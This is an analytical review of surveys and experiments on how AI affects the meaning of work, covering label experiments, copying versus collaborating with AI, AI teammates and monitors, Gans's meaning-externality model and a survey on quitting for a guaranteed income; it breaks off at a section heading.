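This reasoning applies less well to the quality of work. If AI made most jobs less fulfilling, most workers would eventually notice it in their own. Workers know their own tasks well but judge the rest of the economy largely from the news, so their answers about their own jobs are probably better evidence of how jobs will feel. They may still underestimate what AI will be able to do in their occupation.

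### Elon University's questions about meaning

*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, an October 2026 report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, includes more direct questions about meaning. It is based on a survey of American adults, including people who don't work, and gives separate results for workers on some questions.

| Statement or expectation | Who answered | Share |
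|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | All adults | 83% |
| Most jobs will pay too little for a decent lifestyle | All adults | 68% |
| A loss of meaning at work because of AI would cost people their sense of purpose and dignity | All adults | 65% |
| Most available jobs will be dull and unfulfilling | All adults | 62% |
| AI will leave most workers with little control over their futures | All adults | 52% |
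| Comfortable using AI at work, or would welcome it with more training | Workers | 66% |
| Extremely or very confident of adapting their skills for their current job | Workers | 50% |
| Extremely or very confident of controlling their own career path | Workers | 40% |

The center's headline is that Americans fear AI will "hollow out the meaning of work". The statement about purpose and dignity can't support this, because it concerns only what would happen if AI did make work less meaningful. Someone who is sure that AI will make work more meaningful could still agree that losing meaning would be harmful. Agreement mainly reflects how much people think work matters to a person's sense of purpose, and 70% of workers said it mattered to theirs. The expectation of dull jobs supports the headline better, though it concerns the jobs available to people in general, not the respondent's own.

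In an earlier survey by the center, in May 2026, people had to choose between two statements about AI. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 64% chose the statement that AI "will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life", and 36% chose the statement that it will help people find more of both. But the first statement described AI as replacing people in "most tasks", while the second described it as freeing them from "most routine tasks". Respondents may have chosen based on how much they expected AI to take over, and anyone who expected it to take over nearly everything could choose only the pessimistic statement.

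AI users' general expectations were close to those of all adults. In the October report, 80% of adults who had used a language model in the previous week expected a net loss of jobs, compared with 83% of all adults. Among users, 30% thought AI would make it easier for workers to flourish and live meaningful lives in five years' time, 30% thought it would make it harder, and 33% expected both effects equally. Among all adults, 26% said easier and 34% said harder.

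Good experiences with AI don't seem to remove the fear of losing one's job. Gallup found earlier in 2026 that 65% of employees in organizations using AI thought it had improved their productivity, and fewer than one in ten reported a negative effect. Yet 23% of employees in these organizations thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years, compared with 18% of all employees. Those in organizations using AI may work in occupations where AI is more capable, or they may have seen that a team that works faster can manage with fewer people.

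## Whether a task means less when people are told AI did the work

Experiments can test whether AI makes a task feel less worthwhile more directly than polls about the future, which mostly record what people have heard about AI. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked people to judge health slogans and varied only what they were told about AI's part in writing them. People found the task slightly less meaningful when they thought AI had written the slogans, and were less likely to suggest one themselves. In *Replaceable but Employed*, the economist Gans (2026) argues that workers can lose meaning even earlier, as soon as they learn that a machine could do their task.

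### The slogan experiment

Nikolova and colleagues surveyed 1,511 Americans in February and March 2025 and 2,117 Dutch people that April. Both groups came from nationally representative panels, so they reflect the population better than the volunteers in most online experiments do. But only about half of the respondents had a job. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever result looks best.

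Participants read that many people drink too little water and that their task would be to judge slogans for a campaign about it. They rated how meaningful they found this task, from 1 to 7. Everyone then saw the same three slogans and scored each for creativity and persuasiveness. The researchers told a random half of participants that AI-powered marketing software had written the slogans, and the other half that a marketing professional had. Participants then rated the task's meaning again and said how much they trusted the software or the professional to write a good slogan. Finally, they could suggest a slogan of their own.

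Labeling the slogans as AI-written could have made checking them feel either more or less meaningful. A checker may feel that her judgment matters more because no person has vetted the slogans yet, or that AI has already done the interesting part.

The table shows how the answers of people who saw the AI label differed from those of people who saw the human label. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

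| Outcome | United States | Netherlands | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the task's meaning (7-point scale) | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.09\* |
| Share who suggested a slogan (percentage points) | −0.5 | −4.4\* | −3.4\* |
| Trust in the author to be creative (5-point scale) | −0.48\* | −0.31\* | −0.38\* |
| Trust in the author to be persuasive (5-point scale) | −0.50\* | −0.30\* | −0.38\* |
| Creativity of the slogans (5-point scale) | −0.06 | −0.11\* | −0.09\* |
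| Persuasiveness of the slogans (5-point scale) | −0.09 | −0.08\* | −0.09\* |

### A small loss of meaning

In the two countries combined, ratings of the task's meaning fell by 0.087 points more with the AI label than with the human label. This matches the published effect of about 0.07 standard deviations, since the changes in ratings had a standard deviation of 1.310 points. A difference this size would result if about nine in every hundred people lowered their rating by one extra point.

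The researchers also compared the second ratings alone, adjusting for the first, and found a gap of 0.077 points, or 0.05 standard deviations (0.077 / 1.625). This figure is better for comparison with other studies, which mostly use the spread of ratings rather than the spread of changes in ratings. The evidence that the label lowers meaning at all is fairly weak, because the first gap is only just significant at the 5% level, the second just misses it, and neither country's result is significant by itself.

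In the Netherlands, ratings of the task's meaning fell much more over the course of the task than they did because of the AI label. Dutch people who thought a professional had written the slogans rated the task 0.47 points less meaningful afterwards than before, nearly seven times the extra drop with the AI label. The slogans, which they scored slightly below 3 out of 5, may have disappointed them.

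The label lowered ratings of meaning by only an estimated 0.03 points among participants with jobs, compared with 0.15 among those without. This difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that workers are especially sensitive to the label. Nikolova and colleagues also ran 20 tests of whether reactions varied with personality. The only significant result was that the label lowered meaning mainly among less conscientious Dutch people, but chance alone would normally produce about one significant result in 20 tests.

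### Fewer people suggested a slogan

Of all participants, 25.9% suggested a slogan of their own. The AI label lowered this share by 3.4 percentage points, a drop of 13% relative to the overall average, or about 12% relative to the human-label group alone. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers' summary for general readers, mistakenly calls this drop an increase.

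This result came mostly from the Dutch sample. Among Dutch people, the label lowered the share by 4.4 points, from 26.9%, while among Americans it made almost no difference. But the margin of error for Americans runs from a drop of about 6 points to a rise of about 5, so these results don't show that the two countries differ. The American estimate also depends on survey weights, which give more influence to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. The combined analysis, which doesn't use weights, implies a drop of roughly 2 points among Americans.

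Working people's suggestions fell by an estimated 4.6 points, and other people's by 2.3. This is the reverse of the pattern for meaning, though again the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the label may discourage workers from contributing without making the task feel much less meaningful to them.

Nikolova and colleagues suggest that lower effort could help explain why AI raises productivity more in experiments than in the economy as a whole. But writing a slogan without pay is very different from doing a job, as Brookings partly acknowledges. Employees are paid to contribute, and a manager may notice if they stop. The result is more relevant to effort that nobody demands, such as an analyst suggesting a clearer chart for a report that AI drafted.

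### Lower trust and lower ratings

Participants trusted AI about 0.37 standard deviations less than they trusted the professional, and rated the same slogans about 0.11 standard deviations worse when told AI had written them. The lower ratings fit earlier experiments that Nikolova and colleagues review, in which people thought less of paintings and music when they believed AI had made them.

The researchers regard the drop in trust as confirmation that participants had noticed the label. But the trust questions mentioned either AI software or a marketing professional, so the two groups would probably have answered differently even if they had overlooked the label. The slogan ratings are a better check, and among Americans the label did not significantly affect them. Some Americans may therefore have missed the label, and if so, its effect on those who noticed it would be larger than the average.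 Missing the label can't explain why Americans suggested slogans about as often with either label, because they had just answered the trust questions, which identified the author.

Choosing among the slogans may also have felt less meaningful because the slogans seemed worse, as their lower ratings suggest. Or participants might have thought that a campaign that had software write its slogans wasn't taking the problem seriously. Nikolova and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't identify the reason for the loss of meaning.

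### Why another experiment found more effort

*AI bias for creative writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) found that people worked harder after seeing an AI label. According to Nikolova and colleagues, 654 Americans read the opening of a short story by GPT-4, some believing that ChatGPT had written it and others that a person had. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as less authentic and less creative, but they spent as long reading it and would pay as much to read the ending. Participants could also earn the ending by copying out text for one minute, and among those who did, people who had seen the AI label copied about 19% more words.

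The two studies measured different kinds of effort. In one, people did the mechanical work of copying text to get something they wanted. In the other, they had to come up with an idea for a slogan and got nothing in return. Someone may gladly copy text to find out how an AI story ends but see little point in adding her own idea to a campaign that already uses AI to write its slogans.

Selection may also have affected the copying result, because only some participants reached that stage. Suppose keen readers copy 30 words in a minute and lukewarm readers copy 20. If equal numbers of each continue after the human label, the average is 25. If only keen readers continue after the AI label, the average is 30, which is 20% higher even though nobody has tried harder. But the label did not change how much people would pay for the ending, so there is no clear sign that it drove away lukewarm readers.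 The slogan experiment avoids this problem by counting everyone, including those who suggested nothing.

### Gans's model of a replaceable worker

Gans starts from two reasons why people value their work. They like to produce something useful, and they like to know that it depends on their own contribution. A machine that could do the same work weakens the second reason but not the first, even if the employer keeps the worker and never uses the machine.

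According to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a blog post about the paper, the model relies on a "perceived fallback", the value that a worker thinks would be produced without her. Before AI, this might be what a less able colleague would produce. After she sees a convincing demonstration of AI, she thinks the fallback is higher, so her own contribution seems smaller. In the model, the loss of meaning comes from how aware she is that AI could do the task (salience). Whether AI can do it (feasibility) limits what the employer can do.

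A simplified formula, which leaves out much of Gans's model, illustrates the idea:

**Meaning = *a* × value of the work + *b* × (value of the work − perceived fallback)**

Here *a* is how much the worker cares that her work is useful, and *b* is how much she cares that it depends on her. Suppose an analyst's monthly report is worth $300 to her employer, and she thinks a colleague would otherwise write one worth $100. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, the meaning she finds in the task is worth 0.1 × 300 + 0.2 × 200 = $70 to her. If she needs $250 in pay and meaning combined to do it, her employer has to pay her $180.

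She then sees a demonstration that convinces her that AI could write a report worth $250. The meaning falls to 0.1 × 300 + 0.2 × 50 = $40, although her own report is as good as before. If wages adjust fully, her employer has to pay $30 more to keep her on the task, but if they adjust only partly, she bears some of the loss.

### How a demonstration can create demand for the machine

The employer will switch to AI if this condition holds:

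**Value of AI's work − running cost − license fee > value of the analyst's work − her pay**

Suppose that AI costs $145 to run for each report and that wages adjust fully.

| | Analyst, before the demonstration | Analyst, after the demonstration | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the report | $300 | $300 | $250 |
| Pay or running cost | $180 | $210 | $145 |
| What the employer keeps, before any license fee | $120 | $90 | $105 |

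Before the demonstration, the employer would not have used AI even for free, because the analyst left it with $120 and AI would have left it with $105. Afterwards, the analyst leaves it with only $90. AI has not improved and would still leave it with $105, so the employer would now pay up to $15 for a license.

Gans calls this a "meaning externality". An externality is an effect on other people that the decision-maker doesn't have to pay for. The developer in the example can earn $15, but the employer ends up $30 worse off if it pays the full fee. Even if the analyst finds an equally good job, the total gain from producing the report has fallen from $120 to $105. An employer that had built the same tool itself would have had a reason not to show it off, since it would bear the cost of making the analyst's work less meaningful.

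Publicity can be profitable for the developer in the same way. If advertising convinced the analyst that AI's report was worth $280, she would need $216 in pay, and the developer could charge $21 for the same machine. A real improvement to the machine would also raise the fee, but the employer would get a better report. Gans therefore distinguishes technical quality from public salience.

The example depends on wages rising. If the analyst's pay stayed at $180, the employer would still prefer her to AI, and she would bear the whole $30 loss. Low-paid workers with few other options may be more likely to bear such a loss than workers who can easily leave.

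SmarterArticles reports that in the model, meaning can become a burden, making once-meaningful tasks better targets for automation than tasks that never had meaning. In the simplified version, this would happen only if the analyst thought AI's report was worth more than $450, one and a half times the value of hers. She might then feel that writing the report herself deprived her department of a better one.

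Many workers could be replaced by another person long before AI arrived, which seems to be a problem for the model. A nurse may find her work deeply meaningful even though she knows that an equally good nurse could cover her shift. One reply is that the other nurse would have to leave other patients or give up a day off, so the first nurse's work still adds something overall. This reply is weaker when the replacement is AI that can serve any number of departments at once. But the nurse may also value being the one who cares for the patient, even if someone else could have done it. In the formula, that would be part of the meaning that a better fallback doesn't reduce.

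People could also disagree about whether a truthful demonstration does harm just because it makes people feel less needed. According to SmarterArticles, Gans counts meaning as a benefit even when it rests on a false belief, which the demonstration would correct. Someone who thinks people are better off knowing the truth about their work would count less of the loss as harm. Even on that view, the employer could end up paying for a machine that produces less value than the analyst did.

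### How far the experiment supports the model

The slogan experiment fits Gans's general idea that beliefs about AI can change what a task means to people while the task stays the same. But it is not a close test of the model, because participants learned only that AI had written the slogans, not that it could do their own task of judging them. Their contribution was therefore no easier to replace than before, unless they inferred that AI could probably judge slogans too.

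Suggesting a slogan is closer to what Gans describes, because AI had apparently done that same work. The drop in suggestions seems to support him, but the comparison group had also learned that a professional, whom participants trusted more, could write slogans. If people cared only about how well the work would be done without them, those who saw the AI label should have felt more needed and made more suggestions, but they made fewer. Participants may have thought that AI could produce endless slogans at no cost, which would make one more seem pointless. Or they may have reacted to AI for reasons unrelated to being replaceable.

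A closer test would show a random half of workers a convincing demonstration of AI doing their main task and tell the other half nothing about AI. This might still underestimate the effect, because workers who already know what AI can do would learn little from the demonstration. The slogan experiment may have the same problem, since many participants in 2025 must have known that AI could write slogans, whichever label they saw.

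The experiment also can't show whether such an effect would last in a job. Participants did one short task in an online survey, for a campaign in which they had no stake. Brookings suggests that small effects could add up for workers who see AI's output often, but they might instead get used to it. And because the experiment involved no wages or employers, it didn't test the parts of the model about pay, license fees and the decision to automate.

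Gans also draws on the European study of robots, according to SmarterArticles, which quotes a 3.5% loss of meaning for a 389% rise in robots. That figure comes from the same multiplication that exaggerated the loss in the food industry example, but the study's formula gives about 1.4%. The robots in the European study were already in use, so workers may have lost meaning because their tasks had changed, whereas in Gans's model they lose it while their tasks stay the same.

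## How the part AI plays changes meaning in experiments

In the slogan experiment, everyone did the same task and only the label differed. Other experiments change what AI does, and so what the person does. Copying AI's text made a writing task feel less meaningful, while using AI to improve one's own draft made no clear difference. People also expect a job to feel less meaningful when AI takes over the creative part, interrupts with good advice or monitors the worker, but the studies that found this only asked them to imagine the job.

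### Copying AI's text or improving one's own

Lee, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2026) ran the most direct experiment, published in *Scientific Reports*. They recruited professionals in human resources, communications and management on Prolific and gave each two writing tasks similar to those in their jobs, according to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. For the first task, some of the 269 participants wrote without AI and some copied and pasted AI-generated text. The rest collaborated with AI by writing a draft first and then using AI to refine it, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*. Everyone did the second task without AI.

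After each task, participants rated how meaningful they found the work, how much the text felt like their own (psychological ownership) and how confident they were that they could do such work without AI (self-efficacy). They also rated their enjoyment and their satisfaction with the result. The table compares people who copied in the first task with people who wrote both texts alone.

| Rating | After the first task | After the second task, with no AI |
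|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Nearly 20% lower | No lasting loss reported |
| Self-efficacy | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Meaningfulness | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Enjoyment and satisfaction with the result | Up to 29% higher | Satisfaction 21% lower |

One would expect ownership to recover, since the copiers wrote the second text themselves. The loss of meaning seems large compared with the effect of a label. If the scale ran from 1 to 7 and people who wrote alone averaged 5, a 10% drop would be half a point, about six times the drop in the slogan experiment.

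The 21% is a gap between two groups, although Penn State's subheading describes it as a decline. The copiers' ratings probably fell by more than 21%, because they started out happier with their texts than the people who wrote alone. If the people who wrote alone rated both of their texts at 5, for example, the copiers' satisfaction would have fallen from as much as 6.5 to about 4.

### Why the loss outlasted the copying

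The whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so it could only show that the losses lasted for a few minutes and through one change of task. Penn State concludes that returning to work without AI doesn't easily undo them, but that conclusion would need evidence from days or weeks of work.

Lack of practice may explain part of the result. By the second task, the people who wrote alone and those who collaborated had already drafted a text, whereas the copiers were writing for the first time. This may have made the copiers less sure of themselves and less pleased with what they wrote. Lack of practice explains the loss of confidence better than the loss of meaning.

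Yin, one of the researchers, suggests that people who copy see that AI can do the task and could replace them. This is close to Gans's argument that workers lose meaning when they learn a machine could do their job. Yin's explanation could also account for why the collaborators were unaffected, since they watched AI improve a text but not write one from scratch.

But copiers also had almost nothing to do, which could make any task feel empty. A fourth group, told to copy a text by a human colleague, would have helped separate the two explanations. If that group had found the work just as meaningless, the copying would be the cause, not AI. The researchers also told people to copy, while workers who choose to copy may be getting rid of a task they already find pointless, and so would have less meaning to lose.

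### How safe is collaboration?

Collaborators gave ratings similar to those of people who wrote alone, and their satisfaction held up better than the copiers' in the second task. The researchers conclude that active use preserves people's connection to their work. However, the 269 participants were divided into three groups of about 90, so the margin of error for a difference between groups is roughly 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. Collaboration could therefore reduce meaning by 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations without this experiment detecting it. The evidence that collaborating is harmless is weaker than the evidence that it does less harm than copying.

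The order of work may also matter. The collaborators wrote first and then turned to AI, but many people do the reverse. In Epoch AI's July 2026 survey, workers made few or no changes to most of AI's output, which is closer to copying than to what the collaborators did. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers in another study, on the emotional effects of AI-assisted work, advise having AI draft an outline of a performance review, for example, which the manager then tailors. Lee and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether this would protect meaning, because nobody in it started from AI's outline.

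Starting with one's own ideas may help people feel a sense of accomplishment when they use AI. Ghosh and colleagues describe research by Kobiella and others in which some participants felt more accomplished because AI built on their original ideas, while others felt less so because the work had taken so little effort. An analyst who writes her own argument and asks AI to tighten it may therefore feel more accomplished than one who asks AI for an argument and tidies it up.

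*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, reports a larger study that compared AI-assisted with manual completion of a task among 408 participants. AI use reduced both meaning and ownership. This need not contradict Lee and colleagues, because the study did not separate participants who let AI do most of the work from other AI users, and the average depends on how many did so. If half of the AI users lost 10% of the meaning and the other half lost none, the average would still fall by 5%.

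The losses were smaller among people who were satisfied with their jobs. Lopez-Rodriguez and colleagues treat job satisfaction as a buffer against the losses. People with satisfying jobs may have enough other sources of meaning that one task matters less to them. Or satisfied people may have viewed any task the researchers gave them more favorably.

Evidence from people's own jobs is consistent with the experiment but can't establish the cause. Lee and colleagues also surveyed 270 people about their use of AI at work and found similar patterns for tasks other than writing. In a study by Baldeo, people who questioned, adjusted or rejected AI's suggestions felt more confident and felt more ownership of their ideas, according to Asianet Newsable. But people who are already confident may be more willing to reject suggestions, and people who don't care about a task may be more likely to copy.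 The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided who would copy.

### An early gain in satisfaction that faded

The copiers' brief enjoyment resembles a result from the first months of ChatGPT. In 2023, Noy and Zhang gave some professionals access to the chatbot for writing tasks and found that it increased their job satisfaction. Nikolova and colleagues note in their review of earlier experiments that the effect had disappeared after two weeks.

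The result suggests that questions asked right after a task with AI can give too favorable a picture. The novelty may have worn off, or people may have gone back to jobs without such help, so the result doesn't show that satisfaction fades among people who keep using AI.

### Which part of the work AI takes

Several other researchers have used vignette experiments, in which people judge descriptions of situations that differ in one randomly assigned feature. Zhang and Amos (2026) varied which part of a task AI did. According to Nikolova and colleagues, people judged the work less meaningful when AI did the creative part, largely because they thought it would leave less autonomy and fewer chances to use their skills. The job characteristics model links both autonomy and skill variety to motivation.

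Zhang and Amos assigned people to read about AI doing the creative part, so they can attribute the difference in meaning to that. The evidence that autonomy and skill use explain the difference is weaker, because Zhang and Amos did not assign people to different levels of either. A general dislike of the described job could have lowered the ratings of meaning, autonomy and skill use.

Having AI do the dull parts instead may also have a drawback, according to a case study by Waardenburg that Ghosh and colleagues review. An organization gave simple customer service tasks to AI, and its employees spent more of their time on emotional support. They found this work more meaningful, but it felt psychologically heavy, and they missed the breaks that the easy tasks had given them. A payroll clerk who wants AI to take over routine corrections might likewise find it hard to spend all day with angry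 callers, even if she thinks each call matters.

### AI as a coworker

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2022) asked people to judge work with a human or an AI coworker. Nikolova and colleagues report that people thought the task had more significance with a human coworker. This may follow partly from the definition of task significance, since helping a colleague affects another person, whereas helping a machine may not. The result fits the finding from European surveys that relationships at work contribute more to meaning than autonomy does.

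In a later vignette experiment, Sadeghian and colleagues (2024) found that work was more meaningful when people took an active part in decisions and dealt with AI as a teammate than when they only supervised or monitored an automated system. Ghosh and colleagues add that having AI as a superior made work less meaningful. Work can therefore lose meaning even when a person is in charge of the AI, because watching a machine work can also leave someone with little to do. This matches the concern that software developers could end up only approving what agents have written.

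Ghosh and colleagues' experiment helps explain what makes AI an acceptable teammate. Their AI system, TAI, was a Bluetooth speaker in a decorated clay pot, and the researchers triggered its recorded lines by hand. Participants watched four videos of a meeting about everyday matters such as vacation plans, with TAI sitting in front of the team lead. TAI gave either good or poor suggestions, and either waited to be called by name or spoke up unasked. Half of the 50 participants were supervisors or leaders in real life and answered as the team lead. The other half reported to a supervisor and answered as team members, judging the lead's job from outside.

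| What TAI did | Autonomy, lead's view (1 to 5) | Self-efficacy, lead's view (1 to 7) | Motivating potential, lead's view | Motivating potential, team's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions when asked | 3.76 | 4.55 | 46 | 48 |
| Poor suggestions unasked | 3.73 | 3.87 | 44 | 41 |
| Good suggestions when asked | 3.71 | 5.79 | 50 | 41 |
| Good suggestions unasked | 2.44 | 4.21 | 22 | 18 |

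According to the paper's abstract, AI with low competence or low proactivity generally improved how people felt about the work. For the team lead, the advantage of low competence comes almost entirely from the last row. When TAI waited to be asked, good suggestions left the lead's autonomy unchanged and raised self-efficacy by more than a point. An AI system that interrupts with good suggestions takes over the lead's role in front of the team, whereas people can ignore one that interrupts with poor suggestions, even if it is annoying.

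These results support using AI that waits for people, not AI that performs badly. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a study of service robots by Peng and others, in which people preferred a robot that guessed what they needed but let them confirm it. Similarly, many of the Microsoft developers let AI do the work but required their own approval before it took effect.

The drop in autonomy may come partly from what TAI proposed in the videos and not only from when it spoke. In the vacation example, the competent, unprompted TAI told everyone to mark their plans in a digital calendar, while the less competent, reactive version proposed that they email the lead, "and then you can decide". Only the second wording handed the decision back to the lead. The videos also show a single meeting, so it is unclear whether a lead would come to rely on good unasked advice after a month or find it even harder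 to bear.

Team members gave the lead's job a lower score when TAI gave good suggestions than when it gave poor ones, even when TAI waited to be asked. The difference between 48 and 41 could be due to chance with 25 people. If it is real, someone could gain confidence from a capable assistant while colleagues think less of the job. The doctors and IT workers in the interviews had a similar fear about their public image.

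### AI as a safety supervisor

Nikolova's Dutch experiment is about AI that monitors workers instead of helping them with their tasks. In October and November 2025, 2,172 respondents read about a 40-year-old man who works on a large factory's assembly line, attaching parts, checking for defects or packing products. They rated how satisfied they thought he was, and how meaningful and socially useful they thought he found his job.

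They then learned that the factory was introducing a new safety system, which took one of three forms chosen at random:

- **AI alone:** Cameras and wearable devices, such as helmets with sensors, track signs of tiredness, overheating and sudden movements. AI warns workers and recommends breaks.
- **People alone:** Trained supervisors walk through the factory, look for the same signs and give the same kinds of advice.
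- **Both:** AI monitors workers with the cameras and sensors, while supervisors walk around, review its alerts and give the advice.

Respondents rated the job again and then judged the system itself. The table gives the differences from human supervision in standard deviations. An asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Judgment | AI alone | AI and people together |
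|---|---|---|
| Worker's satisfaction | −0.15\* | −0.12\* |
| Meaningfulness of the job | −0.11\* | −0.11\* |
| Social value of the job | −0.10\* | −0.10\* |
| System's respect for workers' dignity | −0.39\* | −0.37\* |
| System's respect for workers' privacy | −0.44\* | −0.43\* |
| System's effectiveness for safety | −0.08 | +0.03 |

The losses in the first three rows are small, but they can be attributed to the technology because each person was randomly assigned a description to read. The Finnish and German surveys don't allow that causal conclusion.

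### Why adding a person barely helped

Nikolova predicted that the combined system would fall between the other two, lowering meaning and satisfaction only modestly, if at all. As well as enforcing rules, supervisors talk to workers, guide them and give them a sense of belonging, which should help to meet the need for relatedness. With the combined system, the worker would keep this contact and still answer to a person rather than an algorithm. AI could also make him feel more competent by helping him to work safely.

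People judged the supervised AI almost exactly as they judged AI alone. The best estimate is that the supervisors restored none of the lost meaning, but this estimate is imprecise. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is wide enough that they could have offset most of the loss or added to it.

People may have disliked the cameras and sensors on the worker's body rather than AI's judgment. Both systems with AI used this equipment, while the human supervisors only walked around and looked. Nikolova writes that the descriptions varied only in who does the monitoring, but they also varied in how closely the worker is watched. If people disliked the equipment, adding a supervisor would not have helped, because the equipment was still there. Judgments of dignity and privacy fell three to four times as much as those of the job, which fits this explanation. An experiment could test it by describing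 human supervisors who watch the same camera images and sensor data.

People may also have reacted to AI with general disapproval. Ratings of the job's social value fell about as much as ratings of its meaningfulness, although Nikolova had expected little change because the man makes the same products however he is monitored. The two ratings correlated at 0.82 after the change, so respondents may have marked the job down on every question without considering each one separately. However, they thought the worker deserved about the same wage with AI monitoring as with human supervision, and slightly less with the combined system.

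Every group in the experiment read about a new system, so the results can't show whether AI monitoring would make the job worse than it was before. They show only that people would rather the factory bring in supervisors than AI monitoring.

AI can also direct people without monitoring their bodies. Ghosh and colleagues mention an experiment by Hemmer and others in which AI passed some cases to people. This raised people's confidence and satisfaction with the task, whether or not they knew that AI was choosing the cases. Ghosh and colleagues link this to a feeling of control, but that explanation is doubtful if the benefit didn't depend on what people knew. AI may have left them the cases they were good at. Workers who object to sensors in their helmets might still welcome software that sends them the problems they solve best.

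### Imagined jobs and real tasks

All these experiments have an advantage over comparisons of AI users with other workers, because people with better jobs can't select themselves into the AI group. But the experiments are less realistic. Zhang and Amos, Sadeghian and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues, and Nikolova all asked people to judge work they had only read about or watched. In the Dutch experiment, people also had to guess how someone else felt, and only about half of them had a job. The effects were not clearly different among those who did.

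Lee and colleagues, Lopez-Rodriguez and colleagues, and Noy and Zhang had people do tasks. The slogan experiment did too, but its participants judged AI's work rather than working with it. On how a task feels, these results deserve more weight than people's predictions, but the tasks were brief and had little bearing on anyone's career. None of the experiments had people work under an AI supervisor for weeks, so the evidence on that role is mainly people's predictions.

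Sample size matters almost as much as realism. Nikolova and colleagues observe that earlier vignette studies found stronger effects than their own but used smaller groups of online participants. Significant findings from such small groups may be overestimates, as may the result for the 99 Finns who called AI fully essential. In an experiment with 90 people per group, a true loss of 0.11 standard deviations would be significant only if chance made it look nearly three times as large. The Dutch experiment had more than 700 people per group, enough for an estimate of 0.11 to be significant. Its small effects are therefore probably a better guide to how strongly people react to a description of AI than the large drop found with Ghosh and colleagues' videos.

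In the Dutch experiment, where people imagined the jobs, satisfaction, meaning and social value all fell together, as if they were answering one question about whether they approved of AI. In the experiment with real tasks, people who copied AI's text enjoyed the task more and were happier with the result, yet found the work less meaningful. Someone who only imagines copying may not foresee both reactions, and a survey of AI users that measures only satisfaction could miss the loss of meaning.

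## How much workers value their work apart from the pay

In *What is Work For?* (2026), Julian Jacobs studied how much people value their jobs by asking workers in four countries how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. About three-quarters said they would leave for an income equal to their full salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it.

The polling organization More in Common ran the survey in June and July 2026. It covered 8,234 working-age adults, about 2,000 each in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Of these, 7,106 were working. Quotas for age, education, region and other traits made the samples resemble each country's workforce, except in India, where 77% of the online respondents were graduates and 84% had white-collar jobs.

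Jacobs is an economist and research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he also wrote *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026) with Alex Imas. Google DeepMind supported the survey and builds AI that could replace some jobs, so it has a stake in how people think about losing them. His conclusion, that a guaranteed income may not make up for a lost job, doesn't obviously serve the company.

### How the Work Values Index sorts people

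Participants rated how important various things were to their working life on a four-point scale. Jacobs averaged eight of the ratings into four scores and placed each worker in the group that matched their highest score.

| Group | What the ratings cover | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose or fulfillment, learning new skills, contributing to society | 33% |
| Financial ("transactional") | Pay, and benefits such as healthcare and pensions | 26% |
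| Social ("community") | A sense of belonging, meeting people | 23% |
| Status | Social status or recognition | 17% |

These are shares of 6,224 workers. Jacobs left out another 882, mostly because they gave all four areas the same score.

Nearly a third of the classified workers had two or three scores tied for highest. Jacobs assigned each of them to the tied group in which fewer workers reached that score. For example, 21% of workers gave the top rating to all three intrinsic items, while 28% gave it to both pay and benefits, so a worker who gives the top rating to all five items counts as intrinsic. If she rates contributing to society one step lower, her intrinsic average drops from 4 to 3.67, and she counts as financial.

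The finding that about three-quarters of workers are motivated mainly by something other than pay depends on this tie-breaking rule. The financial group could have been as large as 58%, rather than 26%, if every tie had included pay and Jacobs had decided them all in its favor. He reports that his comparisons between the groups hold up without the rule, but the sizes of the groups remain uncertain.

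Being in the intrinsic group also doesn't mean that a worker finds their work meaningful. Some may care most about learning new skills. People rated what they consider important, not what their jobs give them, so someone who wants a sense of purpose but finds her job pointless could still count as intrinsic.

### Why income and occupation make little difference

The intrinsic group includes 32% of workers in the poorest third of households and 34% in the richest third. It includes 31% of service and sales workers, 33% of craft workers, 34% of managers and 38% of professionals. Education matters slightly more, with graduates about six percentage points more likely than similar non-graduates to be in this group.

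Jacobs draws on sociological research suggesting that people judge the worth of jobs by several standards at once. An electrician may take pride in her skill and self-reliance regardless of what lawyers think of her trade. This fits the British survey in which pay had almost no correlation with meaningful work.

The index may also hide some differences, because it only ranks each person's priorities against their other priorities. A cleaner and a surgeon can both put purpose first, even if the surgeon's job offers far more of it. The even spread therefore suggests that people in all kinds of jobs want purpose from work, but not that they all get it.

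### A job or a guaranteed income

Jacobs asked workers whether they would quit their job for a guaranteed income of 60% of their salary, with benefits preserved. The offers rose in steps of ten percentage points up to 120%. A slight majority of workers would have quit once the offer reached 80%, about 65% once it reached 90% and about 75% once it reached 100%. Only another 5% would have quit as the offer rose from 100% to 120%.

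His model of this choice comes down to a simple formula:

**Lowest acceptable income = salary + value of the job apart from pay − value of life without the job**

Suppose an analyst earns $60,000 a year. The meaning and company she finds at work are worth $15,000 a year to her, but free time and not having to commute are worth $27,000. She would quit if she were paid $48,000 a year, or 80% of her salary. A colleague with the same salary values the meaning and company just as much, but free time and not having to commute are worth only $2,000 to him. He would need $73,000 to quit, so he would refuse even the 120% offer of $72,000.

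The two workers value meaning equally but give opposite answers. So although most workers say they would give up their job for the same money, this doesn't show that meaning is worth little to them. Refusing 120% of their pay doesn't prove that someone finds great meaning in a job either, since they may have little they would rather do.

Half of the financial group would have left their jobs for 80% of their salary or less. In Jacobs's model, people who care only about pay should want roughly their full salary to leave, so the gap shows how much life outside the job matters.

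### Who would stay

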